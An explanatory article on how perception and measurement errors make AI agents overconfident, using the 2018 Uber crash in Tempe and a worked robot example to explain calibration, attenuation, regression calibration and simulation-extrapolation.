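# How perception errors distort an AI agent's confidence about what to do, and how to correct for them

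## What an agent sees, what it believes and how sure it is

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. It may drive a car, run a warehouse robot or operate a web browser. It relies on readings such as lidar returns, camera detections, numbers on a screen and reward scores. Some readings are wrong, and the difference between a reading and the true state of the world is called perception error. Statisticians have studied the same problem for decades as measurement error or errors-in-variables, largely because epidemiologists wanted to know the effects of diets and exposures that nobody could measure well. An agent that treats a wrong reading as exact can be nearly certain that it should take an action that a better-informed agent would never take.

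### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data, and the times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

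The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". Most categories had a typical goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. To predict an object's path, the system combined its goal with its earlier positions. Whenever the object's category changed, the system discarded those positions and started again.

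| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later ones) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
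| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had built in a one-second wait before any emergency response. When the wait ended, with 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The car was doing about 39 mph when it hit her.

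The sensors tracked the woman the whole time. Her successive positions pointed across the road, and a system that had kept them could have predicted her path. This system repeatedly misclassified her, and its design turned each mistake about her category into a mistake about her motion. The switching between categories was also evidence that some of the classifications were wrong, since nothing on a road changes from a car into a bicycle. Yet the vehicle held its speed until it began to slow for a planned turn.

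After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its category changed, and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because Uber made several changes at once, the simulation doesn't show how much losing the history contributed to the crash. Perception error was also only one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while her attention was on her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

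### From the true state to the action

The same steps recur in any agent:

true state (X) → reading (W) → belief → action → outcome (Y)

In Tempe, the true state was a woman walking across the road. One reading was "vehicle", the belief was that the vehicle would stay still, and the action was to drive on.

Engineers compute confidence at several points along this line. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates a robot's perception uncertainty (has it identified the objects in front of it?) from its decision uncertainty (does its plan meet the requirements of the task?), and notes that decision uncertainty can persist when perception is perfect. Other work attaches one number to the whole task. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates a robot's chance of eventual success from its camera images and joint positions so far, and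 *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does the same for a language-model agent from the history the agent has observed. A robot's action probabilities can also serve as a confidence signal, but a poor one without further training. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that imitating demonstrations does not teach a robot whether its behaviour will succeed, and that the robot can keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp.

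All of these numbers depend on W, because W is all the agent has. That is no fault in itself. The correct confidence in an action a after a reading w averages over the states that could lie behind the reading:

P(success | w, a) = sum over x of P(success | x, a) × P(x | w)

The agent's confidence goes wrong when it puts w in place of x and skips the averaging. Suppose driving on succeeds 99% of the time when the path is clear and 10% of the time when something blocks it. Suppose also that something is blocking the path in 5% of the cases where the detector reports "clear". The correct confidence after a "clear" report is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 94.6%. An agent that takes "clear" as a fact states 99%, so it expects one failure in a hundred such cases when the average is more than five.

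### Sure of the action, sure of the goal

An agent can be rightly confident in an action and still be pursuing the wrong goal. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses the example request "find me a shirt", which gives no colour or size. A shopping agent may be 95% sure that its next click will add a blue shirt to the basket. This is its action confidence, a stated probability or interval for how good an action will be. Goal confidence is how sure the agent is about what it should achieve, which here includes whether the user wanted blue. An agent should ask the user a question when its goal confidence is low, but low action confidence is a reason to act carefully.

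Matsnev had agents report their doubt about the request as a separate number and ask the user whenever it passed a threshold. The test tasks included a household simulation in which half the requests lacked necessary details. Averaged over five language models, this raised the F1 score for asking (which rewards asking when details are missing and penalises needless questions) by 73% over a prompt that elicited a single confidence number. However, the doubt score measures gaps in the request, so it doesn't guard against an agent misreading a complete one.

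### Calibration and coverage

An agent's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right, so that claims made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It is computed by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If an agent says 90% on 60 tasks and succeeds on 45 (75%), and says 60% on 40 other tasks and succeeds on 24 (60%), its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

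Agents can miss this standard by a wide margin. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models, since replaced by newer ones, and had a second agent on the same model review each solution. The reviewers' predicted success rates averaged 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Program code reaches an agent character for character, so perception error in the ordinary sense can hardly explain these gaps. Overconfidence has other sources, which correcting perception errors will not remove.

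Confidence can be well calibrated without helping much to predict which tasks will succeed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the three models, a simple rescaling of the stated probabilities reduced the calibration error to 0.01. But this kind of rescaling doesn't change how tasks rank by confidence, and that ranking separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance.

For intervals and regions, the matching idea is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval or region contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Bhatt and colleagues use conformal prediction, which uses labelled images to find how large the agent's set of possible answers must be to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The guarantee holds if new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so a robot calibrated on daytime images has no such guarantee at night. The chosen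 rate is also an average over all images, so coverage on hard ones can be much lower.

### Kinds of perception error

How an error distorts confidence depends on what it varies with. Under classical error the reading scatters around the true state:

W = X + U, where U averages zero and is independent of X

A forklift's rangefinder might return 4.9, 5.2 and 5.0 metres for a shelf 5 metres away. Because of such errors, its readings vary more than the true distances do. The reliability ratio is the variance of the true state divided by the variance of the reading, and it gives the share of the variation that is real. Rules that an agent learns from such readings tend to understate effects, which statisticians call attenuation.

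Berkson error runs in the opposite direction, with the true state scattering around the reading:

X = W + U, where U averages zero and is independent of W

A heating controller that applies one average temperature for a whole floor to every room makes Berkson errors. With this kind of error, the reading is already the best guess at the true state, whereas with classical error an unusually high reading is probably high partly by chance, so the best guess lies closer to the average. In a linear rule, Berkson error makes the estimated effect less precise but leaves it right on average. An engineer who mistakes Berkson error for classical error will therefore adjust an estimate that was already right on average.

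Real instruments depart from both patterns. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) describes systematic error, W = ψ + θX + U, where ψ is a constant shift and θ scales the true value X. It also describes errors that grow with the true value. A robot's stereo camera has this kind of error, because its depth estimates get worse with distance.

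Errors also differ in whether they carry information about the outcome. An error is non-differential if, once the true state is known, the reading adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. Random pixel noise in a delivery robot's camera usually qualifies. Error caused by rain is differential, because rain both degrades a car's estimate of the distance to an obstacle and lengthens its braking distance. Even if the agent knew the true distance, a badly wrong reading would be a sign that the car may not stop in time. If the agent also measures the rain and uses it, the problem may go away. The most common correction, regression calibration, relies crucially on non-differential error, as Keogh and White stress.

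That assumption may not hold for machines. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) observes that unstable detections of pedestrians often reflect crowding or occlusion. People also walk differently in a crowd, so a tracker's mistakes probably help predict where pedestrians will go next.

Even non-differential error does not always push estimates towards zero. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes one exception, in which the errors in input and outcome depend on each other, as when both come from the same questionnaire. The same thing can happen when a robot uses one camera both to locate an object and to judge whether the grasp succeeded, because a smear on the lens causes errors in both.

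### Finding out how large the error is

Any correction requires some knowledge of the error, which the readings alone rarely provide. The most informative source is a validation sample, a set of cases where both the reading and the true state are known. Da Silva Martins and colleagues built one by comparing a tracker's output with hand-annotated pedestrian positions. Such a sample shows shifts, scale errors, spread and whether the spread grows with the true value. For categories, it provides a confusion matrix, a table of how often the system reads each true category as itself or as another category. If the sample also records outcomes, it can reveal differential error.

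Establishing the true state for a validation sample takes work, and even annotators are inexact. Da Silva Martins and colleagues assumed that their annotations had errors with a standard deviation of about 0.1 metres. Also, a sample from one place or season may not represent the error in another. Some corrections, including several in the software package *mecor* (2021), can use an external validation sample, from outside the main data, but the user must then assume that the error behaves the same way in both.

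An easier way to estimate the error variance is for the agent to take two readings of each of many distances. If the errors are classical, independent and equal in variance, subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true distance, so the variance of the differences is twice the error variance. For example, if the differences have a variance of 0.08 square metres, the error variance is 0.04 square metres, a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If the readings as a whole have a variance of 0.20 square metres, the reliability ratio is (0.20 − 0.04) / 0.20 = 0.8.

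A constant shift cancels when one repeated measurement is subtracted from another, so repetition cannot reveal it. Keogh and White list the shift, the scale factor and the correlation between errors as quantities that repeats cannot estimate. A study with systematic error needs a separate reference measurement on some of its subjects, according to the *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*.

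Correlation is the worst of these for a machine that takes many readings a second, because tracking errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. Suppose the error variance is 0.04 and successive errors have a correlation of 0.9. The differences between successive readings then have a variance of only 0.008, and the agent halves this to estimate an error variance of 0.004, a tenth of the true value. A frozen sensor would appear to have no error at all. Disagreement between repeated readings is still strong evidence of error, and the Tempe car's readings disagreed many times.

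The remaining source is an instrument, in the econometricians' sense of the word: a second signal Z that is related to the true state but not to the error in the reading. (Epidemiologists also use "instrument" for any measuring device.) Imagine a robot that estimates the weight of its load by camera and learns how weight affects stopping distance. The current that its motor draws while lifting rises with the true weight and has nothing to do with the camera's mistakes. It need not measure weight in kilograms, or even without bias. If the effect is linear and the camera's error is classical,

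effect of weight = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, W)

With covariances of 1.0 and 0.5, the effect is 1.0 / 0.5 = 2. If an ordinary regression on the camera's estimate gives 1.6, the reliability ratio is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8, so a fifth of the variance in the camera's estimates is error.

The estimate is valid only if Z is unrelated both to the camera's error and to anything else that affects stopping, and data from a single instrument cannot confirm that. For example, a failing battery that alters the motor current and also weakens the brakes would invalidate the estimate. If the instrument is only weakly related to the true state, the estimate is very unstable. The method also doesn't correct a scale error in the camera, which carries over into the result.

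*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that knowing the size of the error allows a valid estimate of how the outcome and the true state are related, though that estimate is more variable. Knowing the error's size does not recover the true state in any single case.

### Readings treated as exact

Machine learning usually divides uncertainty into doubt about the model and randomness in the outcome. *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (2021) adds what that division leaves out, the uncertainty of the input. For non-differential error the arithmetic is simple:

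Var(Y | W) = average of Var(Y | X) given W + variance of E(Y | X) given W

The first term is how much the outcome would vary even if the agent knew the true state. The second is the additional variance that comes from the agent not knowing that state. An agent that treats its reading as exact reports only the first term.

An agent may need to forecast where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. People change pace, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres even when their present speed is known. If the true speed also has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres per second around the agent's reading, that contributes a standard deviation of 0.8 metres over two seconds, and the total is the square root of 0.25 + 0.64, or 0.94 metres. An agent that ignores the error in its speed reading calculates a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.98 metres, which contains the pedestrian's actual position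 only about 70% of the time.

Measured shortfalls are often larger. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that most forecasters receive only the most likely position of each road user. They tested one such model, Trajectron++, on driving data, measuring how often the true position fell inside a region that should contain it 86% of the time. For forecasts one second ahead, the rate was about 38% when the tracks came from annotated vehicle positions and about 13% when they came from a real detector and tracker. The model was overconfident even with annotated positions, and perception error seems to have made the overconfidence much worse.

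Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested three forecasters trained on clean pedestrian tracks by giving them imperfect ones, using three datasets. The forecasters' 95% regions should have contained the pedestrian's true future position 95% of the time, but they fell short in all nine combinations of forecaster and dataset. Coverage ranged from 83.3% down to 25.6%, and in the worst case the regions were smaller than a square metre. Some of the shortfall may come from the forecasters rather than the tracks, since a model that predicts the wrong turn will miss however good the tracks are. But training the same models on tracker output, with the same loss function, raised coverage in every combination and brought the worst case up to 73.2%.

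Cleaning up the readings first does not reliably fix the problem. A Kalman filter, which smooths a track as it comes in, made the forecasts more accurate in all nine combinations but reduced coverage in four. In those four, the forecasters produced much smaller regions around the smoothed tracks, and the gain in accuracy was not enough to compensate.

More data of the same kind can also do harm. Suppose a rangefinder overstates distance by 0.3 metres, with additional random error that has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an agent averages its readings and computes a standard 95% confidence interval. With 10 readings, the interval contains the true distance about 84% of the time. With 100, this falls to about 15%, and with 1,000 the interval almost never contains it.

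## Correcting a decision rule learned from noisy measurements

An agent often learns a decision rule from past readings and outcomes. For example, the robot that judges the weight of its load by camera may record each estimate and the distance it then needed to stop, and use these records to decide how early to brake. Statistical methods can undo the attenuation in such a rule, but the corrected rule can predict worse than the uncorrected one.

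### How noise flattens a slope

Suppose that each extra kilogram of true weight adds 2 centimetres to the stopping distance:

Y = a + 2X + e, and W = X + U

Here Y is the stopping distance, X the true weight and W the camera's estimate of that weight. The true weights have a mean of 10 kilograms and a variance of 4. The camera's error U is classical and has a variance of 1. The term e covers everything else that affects stopping distance. It also has a variance of 1 and is independent of X and U.

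Fitting a straight line by ordinary least squares gives a slope of Cov(W, Y) / Var(W). Because U is unrelated to X and e, it adds nothing to the covariance, but it adds its whole variance to the denominator:

Cov(W, Y) = 2 × Var(X) = 8

Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(U) = 4 + 1 = 5

fitted slope = 8 / 5 = 1.6

In general, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability ratio, which is 4/5 = 0.8 here. The slope is attenuated because high readings are partly overestimates. If the weights and errors are normally distributed, loads that the camera measures at 14 kilograms actually average 13.2, so they stop sooner than true 14-kilogram loads would. Classical error in the stopping distances would make the slope less precise but leave it right on average.

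The robot has no sign that anything is wrong. Given a reading, the true weight still has a variance of 0.8, which contributes 2² × 0.8 = 3.2 to the variance of the stopping distance. Other variation adds 1, for a total of 4.2. With 10,000 recorded stops, the standard error of the slope is the square root of 4.2 / (10,000 × 5), or about 0.009. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1.58 to 1.62, even though the true slope of 2 is more than 40 standard errors from the estimate.

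More data makes this worse, as it did with the rangefinder that overstated distances. The interval contains the true slope about half the time with 20 stops but only about 1% of the time with 100. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, found the same pattern in simulated blood pressure data with a reliability ratio of 0.625. As the sample grew from 125 to 1,000 people, coverage of the uncorrected 95% intervals fell from 91% to 45%.

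### Several inputs and curved relationships

With more than one input, noise in one of them can distort the estimated effect of another. Suppose the robot also measures the height of each load, without error, and that height has no effect on stopping distance once weight is known. Taller loads tend to be heavier, with a correlation of 0.5. A regression on both inputs gives a slope of 1.5 for weight and a false slope of 0.5 per standard deviation of height, because the camera captures only part of the variation in true weight and height predicts some of the rest. With 10,000 stops, the interval for the false effect is about 0.46 to 0.54, so the robot would be nearly certain of it. If each standard deviation of height really shortened the stopping distance by 0.3 centimetres, the fitted effect would be +0.2, which has the wrong sign.

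The slope for weight also fell further, from 1.6 to 1.5. Once the regression accounts for height, the effect of weight is estimated only from the variation in weight that height doesn't explain. The variance left is 3 rather than 4, while the error variance is still 1, so the attenuation factor is 3/4. A sensor that seems excellent can therefore still cause strong attenuation. In one set of simulations, Nab and Groenwold made true blood pressure depend so heavily on age that the reliability ratio rose to 0.98, but the age-adjusted slope still shrank to 0.625 of its true value, as it had before.

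When only one input has classical error, a test for whether that input has any effect keeps its usual rate of false alarms but misses more real effects. The *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* says that this false alarm rate is no longer guaranteed when other inputs also contain errors, and that the bias can then go in any direction.

Noise causes a different problem when the relationship is curved. Suppose the robot's brakes always overheat with loads above 12 kilograms and never with lighter ones. Of the loads that the camera measures at 11 kilograms, about 9% will overheat the brakes because they actually weigh more than 12. That share rises to 33% at a reading of 12 kilograms and 91% at 14. The robot therefore learns a gradual rise in risk instead of a sudden jump. Its curve is too steep below 12 kilograms, where the true risk stays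 at zero, and too shallow at 12.

For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, multiplying by the attenuation factor is only an approximation, but it works well when the effect is small to moderate or the error is small. For more flexible curves, statisticians are still comparing the available corrections. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a blinded simulation study that would compare them.

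### Moment correction and regression calibration

The simplest correction for a linear rule reverses the derivation above. It is called a moment correction because it uses only variances and covariances:

1. Fit the ordinary regression of stopping distance on the camera's estimate. The slope is 1.6.
2. Calculate the variance of the camera's estimates, which is 5.
3. Estimate the error variance from a validation sample or from repeated readings. Here it is 1.
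4. Calculate the reliability ratio: (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8.
5. Divide the slope by this ratio: 1.6 / 0.8 = 2.

Regression calibration corrects the readings instead of the slope:

1. In a validation sample, regress the true weight on the camera's estimate and any other inputs to the rule. With the camera as the only input, the result is: expected weight = 10 + 0.8 × (W − 10).
2. Replace every reading in the main data with its expected weight. A reading of 14 becomes 13.2, and a reading of 8 becomes 8.4.
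3. Regress stopping distance on the replaced values. The slope is 2.
4. Calculate a standard error that includes the uncertainty from step 1.

For one input with classical error, the two methods give the same answer. Regression calibration is easier to extend to several inputs. It also corrects for a camera whose readings are off by a constant amount or proportion, because the regression in step 1 accounts for both. If the robot has only repeated readings, the software package *mecor* regresses the second reading on the first in step 1. In this example that also gives 0.8, because the two readings have only the true weight in common.

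Regression calibration works less well when the relationship is curved. In the brake example, it replaces a reading of 12 kilograms with an expected weight of 11.6. A third of the loads that read 12 kilograms overheat the brakes, although no load that truly weighs 11.6 kilograms would. The correction shifts and stretches the learned curve, but the curve still rises gradually where the true risk jumps.

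### The price of a correction

A corrected slope is less certain than an uncorrected one. If the robot's engineers know the error variance exactly, the standard error rises from 0.009 to 0.013. Usually they have to estimate the variance, and with a validation sample of 500 loads, the standard error is about 0.046. The 95% interval then runs from 1.91 to 2.09, five times as wide as the uncorrected slope's interval. Recording a million more stops would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the validation sample.

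Step 4 is easy to forget. Ordinary regression software treats the replaced values as exact and reports a standard error of 0.011, so its "95%" interval would contain the true slope only about 37% of the time. The robot's slope would be right on average, but the robot would be far too confident in it. One remedy is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole procedure on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the estimated slope varies. *mecor* resamples the validated cases separately from the rest and also offers formulas for the standard error.

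If the engineers recorded stopping distances for the 500 validated loads, they can regress stopping distance directly on true weight. In this example, that gives a standard error of 0.022, half that of the corrected estimate, even though it ignores the 10,000 camera-only records. Averaging the two estimates, with the more precise one counting for more, lowers the standard error to about 0.020. The direct estimate is this precise here because little besides weight affects stopping distance. When the outcome is noisier, the large data set contributes more to the combined estimate.

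Nab and Groenwold give an example with real data on blood pressure and kidney function in pregnant women. Using one blood pressure reading per woman, they found that an extra 10 mmHg was associated with a rise of 1.18 micromoles per litre in creatinine, a marker of kidney function (95% interval 0.14 to 2.23). Four readings taken half an hour apart gave a reliability ratio of about 0.6. Regression calibration raised the estimate to 2.04 (0.22 to 4.23). The corrected estimate is much larger, but the evidence for an effect is about as weak as before.

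A correction can take an estimate further from the truth. Dividing the slope by a reliability ratio below 1 also magnifies its random error, which matters most when the sample is small or the readings are poor. In the simulations with 125 people, the average squared error was 0.015 for the uncorrected slope and 0.026 after regression calibration. The uncorrected estimates were too low on average but varied much less.

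When differential error rules out regression calibration, multiple imputation is an alternative. It treats the unknown true values as missing data. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, demonstrate it on synthetic data modelled on the health records of 10,335 mothers and their children, of which a nurse had checked 996. They used the checked records to learn how the true values relate to the variables that the unchecked records also contain, including the recorded outcome. They then filled in plausible true values for the remaining records several times, ran the analysis on each completed data set and combined the results. The estimated associations were often stronger than in the uncorrected analysis, and the standard errors were larger. The method depends on a good model for filling in the values, which can be hard to fit when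 few records have been checked.

### When the error variance is a guess

Sometimes there is no validation sample and there are no repeated readings. A sensitivity analysis then repeats the correction for a range of plausible error variances. For the robot, the corrected slope is 8 / (5 − assumed error variance):

| Assumed error variance | Reliability ratio | Corrected slope | Implied variance of e |
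|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 4.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.78 | 2.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 2.11 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 2.29 | −1.29 |

The last row is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. Stopping distances have a total variance of 17, and a slope of 2.29 would require a larger one. The largest error variance compatible with the data is about 1.24, so the true slope lies between 1.6 and 2.125, apart from sampling error. These limits hold only if the relationship is linear and the error is classical.

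If everything is normally distributed, the data alone cannot narrow the range further. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (Jiang and Ma, 2024) points out that such a linear model has no unique solution when both the error variance and the outcome noise are unknown, but that knowing the outcome noise is enough to make the solution unique. The robot's engineers could therefore have the robot stop repeatedly with the same load, without testing the camera. The variance of those stopping distances estimates the variance of e, and if it is 1, the correct row is the one with a slope of 2.

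An analysis can give more weight to more plausible guesses. Nab and Groenwold reran the blood pressure example as if they had only one reading per woman. They drew the assumed error variance repeatedly from a triangular distribution between 37 and 59, with its peak at 48. The corrected effects ranged from 1.75 to 2.38, with a median of 2.03, and the lower limits of the intervals were all above zero. The exact guess therefore changed the estimated size of the effect but not the conclusion that blood pressure and creatinine are related.

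### Predicting with the same sensor

If the robot only needs to predict its stopping distance from the camera's estimate, it should normally leave the slope at 1.6. The prediction errors then have a variance of 4.2. If it applied the true slope of 2 to the raw estimates, each kilogram of camera error would become 2 centimetres of prediction error, and the variance would rise to 1 + 2² × 1 = 5.0.

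The effect on the robot's confidence is more serious. If it uses the slope of 2, treats the camera's estimate as exact and allows only for the variance of e, its 95% prediction intervals are plus or minus 1.96 centimetres, but they contain the actual stopping distance only about 62% of the time. The uncorrected rule's intervals are plus or minus 4 centimetres and contain the actual distance about 95% of the time, because the scatter in its training data already included the camera's errors.

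Applying the true slope to raw readings is a mistake, but the robot can apply it to expected weights without harm. If a reading is 1 kilogram above average, the expected weight is 0.8 kilograms above average, and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the prediction is the same as the uncorrected rule's.

One reason to model the error even when the sensor stays the same is that an engineer may know the shape of the relationship between the true state and the outcome, but not the more complicated shape that noise turns it into. In Jiang and Ma's numerical experiments, using this knowledge gave substantially better predictions than fitting the outcome directly to the noisy readings. Their method also assumes a distribution for the true states, but if that assumption is wrong, the coverage of its intervals still approaches the intended level in large samples.

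The old rule can become inaccurate even with the same camera, because the reliability ratio also depends on the loads. If the robot keeps its camera and brakes but moves to a warehouse where loads average 14 kilograms instead of 10, true stopping distances rise by 8 centimetres on average, while the old rule predicts a rise of only 6.4. The robot will then tend to brake too late.

### Predicting with a different sensor

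Now suppose dirt on the lens raises the camera's error variance from 1 to 4. The old rule still multiplies readings by 1.6, so its prediction errors have a variance of 0.4² × 4 + 1 + 1.6² × 4 = 11.88. The robot continues to state 95% intervals of plus or minus 4 centimetres, but they now contain the actual stopping distance about 76% of the time.

The correction is useful here. With the dirty lens, the reliability ratio is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so the best slope for raw readings is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Given a reading, the true weight now has a variance of 2, so the prediction variance is 1 + 2² × 2 = 9 and the 95% interval is plus or minus 5.9 centimetres. The engineers can calculate this without recording any new stops, provided they know the error variance before and after the change. If new stops are easy to record, they can instead refit the rule on readings from the dirty camera.

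A better camera causes the opposite problem. If the error variance falls to 0.25, the old intervals contain the stopping distance more than 99% of the time. The robot is then less confident than it should be and leaves more room than it needs.

Medical researchers have studied this problem because hospitals often measure patients differently from the studies that produced their prediction models. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) gives the example of scans made on different types of machine with different settings. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated 432 combinations of measurement quality when a model is built and when it is used. They reported the calibration slope, which compares predicted with actual differences in risk on the log-odds scale. The ideal slope is 1. A lower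 slope means the predictions are too extreme, and a higher one means they are too cautious.

When the measurement error was the same in both settings, the calibration slope was 1, however noisy the measurements. For models with a single input, noisier measurements at the time of use lowered the slope to between 0.25 and 0.43. When the only change was added random noise, the slope was 0.38. At that slope, if half of all patients have the outcome, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 70%. More precise measurements at the time of use raised the slope to between 2.16 and 3.16. They also generally made the models better at ranking patients by risk, so a team that checked only the ranking would have missed the miscalibration. A constant shift in the measurements barely affected the slope but made the predicted risks too high overall.

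Effects in real data were usually smaller. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, examined nine changes in how predictors were measured in models for ovarian cancer, hereditary bowel cancer and early pregnancy. They built and tested each model on the same patients, so differences between groups could not explain the results. Calibration slopes ranged from 0.50 to 1.67, but both extremes came from a switch between blood and urine tests in a data set of 75 women, and the intervals around them were wide. In the two large data sets, with 5,914 and 19,866 patients, the slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.08.

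The slope of 0.71 came from a change in data processing. The original ovarian cancer model capped one tumour measurement at 50 millimetres, and the researchers tested the effect of a user forgetting the cap. The predicted risks became too extreme and, on average, too high. A robot would face the same problem if its training software clipped or smoothed the sensor values and its onboard software did not. By contrast, replacing a tumour's largest diameter with its mean diameter made little difference.

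The same study recommends matching the measurements between settings when collecting the data, rather than correcting for error afterwards, and warns that a correction may increase the mismatch. For the robot, a corrected slope of 2 suits exact weights, which no camera provides.

Engineers who expect a sensor to change can estimate beforehand how much worse a model's predictions will be. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, present a procedure for this and apply it to a model of diabetes risk. The model's test data contained body mass index from medical examinations, but they supposed that clinics would use patients' own reports of height and weight. They took plausible ranges for the shift, scale and random error of such reports from published comparisons, distorted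 the measured values to match, and checked the model's predictions again. The ranking of patients hardly changed. In the worst cases, predicted risks were about 1.5 times too high, but the average risk was only about 1%, so they judged that clinical decisions were unlikely to change.

For the robot, the equivalent is to add random noise with a variance of 3 to the clean camera's records, which brings the total error variance to 4. Refitting then gives the slope of 1.0 that suits a dirty lens. Adding noise cannot directly imitate a better camera, but simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) measures how the result changes as noise is added and extrapolates back to estimate the result with no measurement error.

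### Which slope to use

| Purpose | Slope for the robot | What the engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from the same camera, with similar loads | 1.6, applied to raw readings | the recorded stops |
| Predict from a camera whose error variance has risen to 4 | 1.0, applied to raw readings | the old and new error variances, or new stops |
| Estimate the effect of changing the weight | 2, applied to the true change | the error variance, or a validation sample |

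The third purpose arises whenever an agent plans to change the true state. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to pick up another crate, correctly labelled as 5 kilograms. The crate will add 10 centimetres to the robot's stopping distance. The uncorrected rule predicts 8, and the narrow interval around its slope puts the average increase between 7.9 and 8.1. Using the same camera as before doesn't make the uncorrected rule accurate here, because the 5 kilograms is a true weight with no camera error to discount. With the slope from the 500-load validation sample, the interval is 9.5 to 10.5 centimetres.

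Even the corrected slope measures the effect of adding weight only if heavier loads don't differ in some other way that affects stopping. If the robot tends to carry heavy loads on a smoother floor, for instance, the slope combines the effects of floor and weight, and removing the camera's error won't separate them. The correction also works only if the robot's reactions to its readings didn't affect the data. If the robot brakes more gently whenever the camera reports a heavy load, the camera's errors change the stopping distances themselves.

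## Simulation-extrapolation: adding noise to estimate the result without it

The statisticians J. R. Cook and L. A. Stefanski published simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) in 1994. It estimates the result without error by working back from results on noisier data. Engineers only have to simulate the sensor's error and refit the rule, without deriving a formula for the bias, so they can try SIMEX on rules too complicated for a moment correction.

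### The procedure

1. Estimate the error variance from repeated readings or a validation sample. For the robot's camera, it is 1.
2. Choose several noise levels, λ, starting at 0.
3. At each level, add simulated random error with a variance of λ times the error variance to every reading, and refit the rule.
4. Repeat step 3 many times with fresh random errors, and average the fitted slopes at each level.
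5. Fit a curve to the averages.
6. Read the curve at λ = −1.

*Measurement errors in control risk regression* (Guolo, 2021) uses the conventional settings: noise levels of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with 200 repeats and a quadratic curve.

We evaluate the curve at λ = −1 because the readings already contain error before we add more. The variances of independent errors add up, so the total error variance is (1 + λ) times the original. It doubles at λ = 1 and reaches zero at λ = −1. Noise can't have a negative variance, so we have to extrapolate to get the result at λ = −1.

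There is a mathematical reason to expect extrapolation to λ = −1 to work. The simulated error is a random number multiplied by the square root of λ, which is imaginary at λ = −1. Stefanski and Cook (1993) proved in *Simulation-Extrapolation* that, for a sufficiently smooth calculation, this imaginary noise cancels the real noise on average. They called it "anti-measurement error". For example, the square of a noisy reading is too large on average by the total error variance, which is (1 + λ) times the original variance and therefore zero at λ = −1.

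For the robot, the true slope is 2 and the true weights have a variance of 4:

| Added noise (λ) | Total error variance | Average fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8/5 = 1.600 |
| 1 | 2 | 8/6 = 1.333 |
| 2 | 3 | 8/7 = 1.143 |

At −1, the quadratic through these three points equals 3 × 1.600 − 3 × 1.333 + 1.143 = 1.943. SIMEX has recovered about 86% of the slope that the noise removed.

### Large errors and the choice of curve

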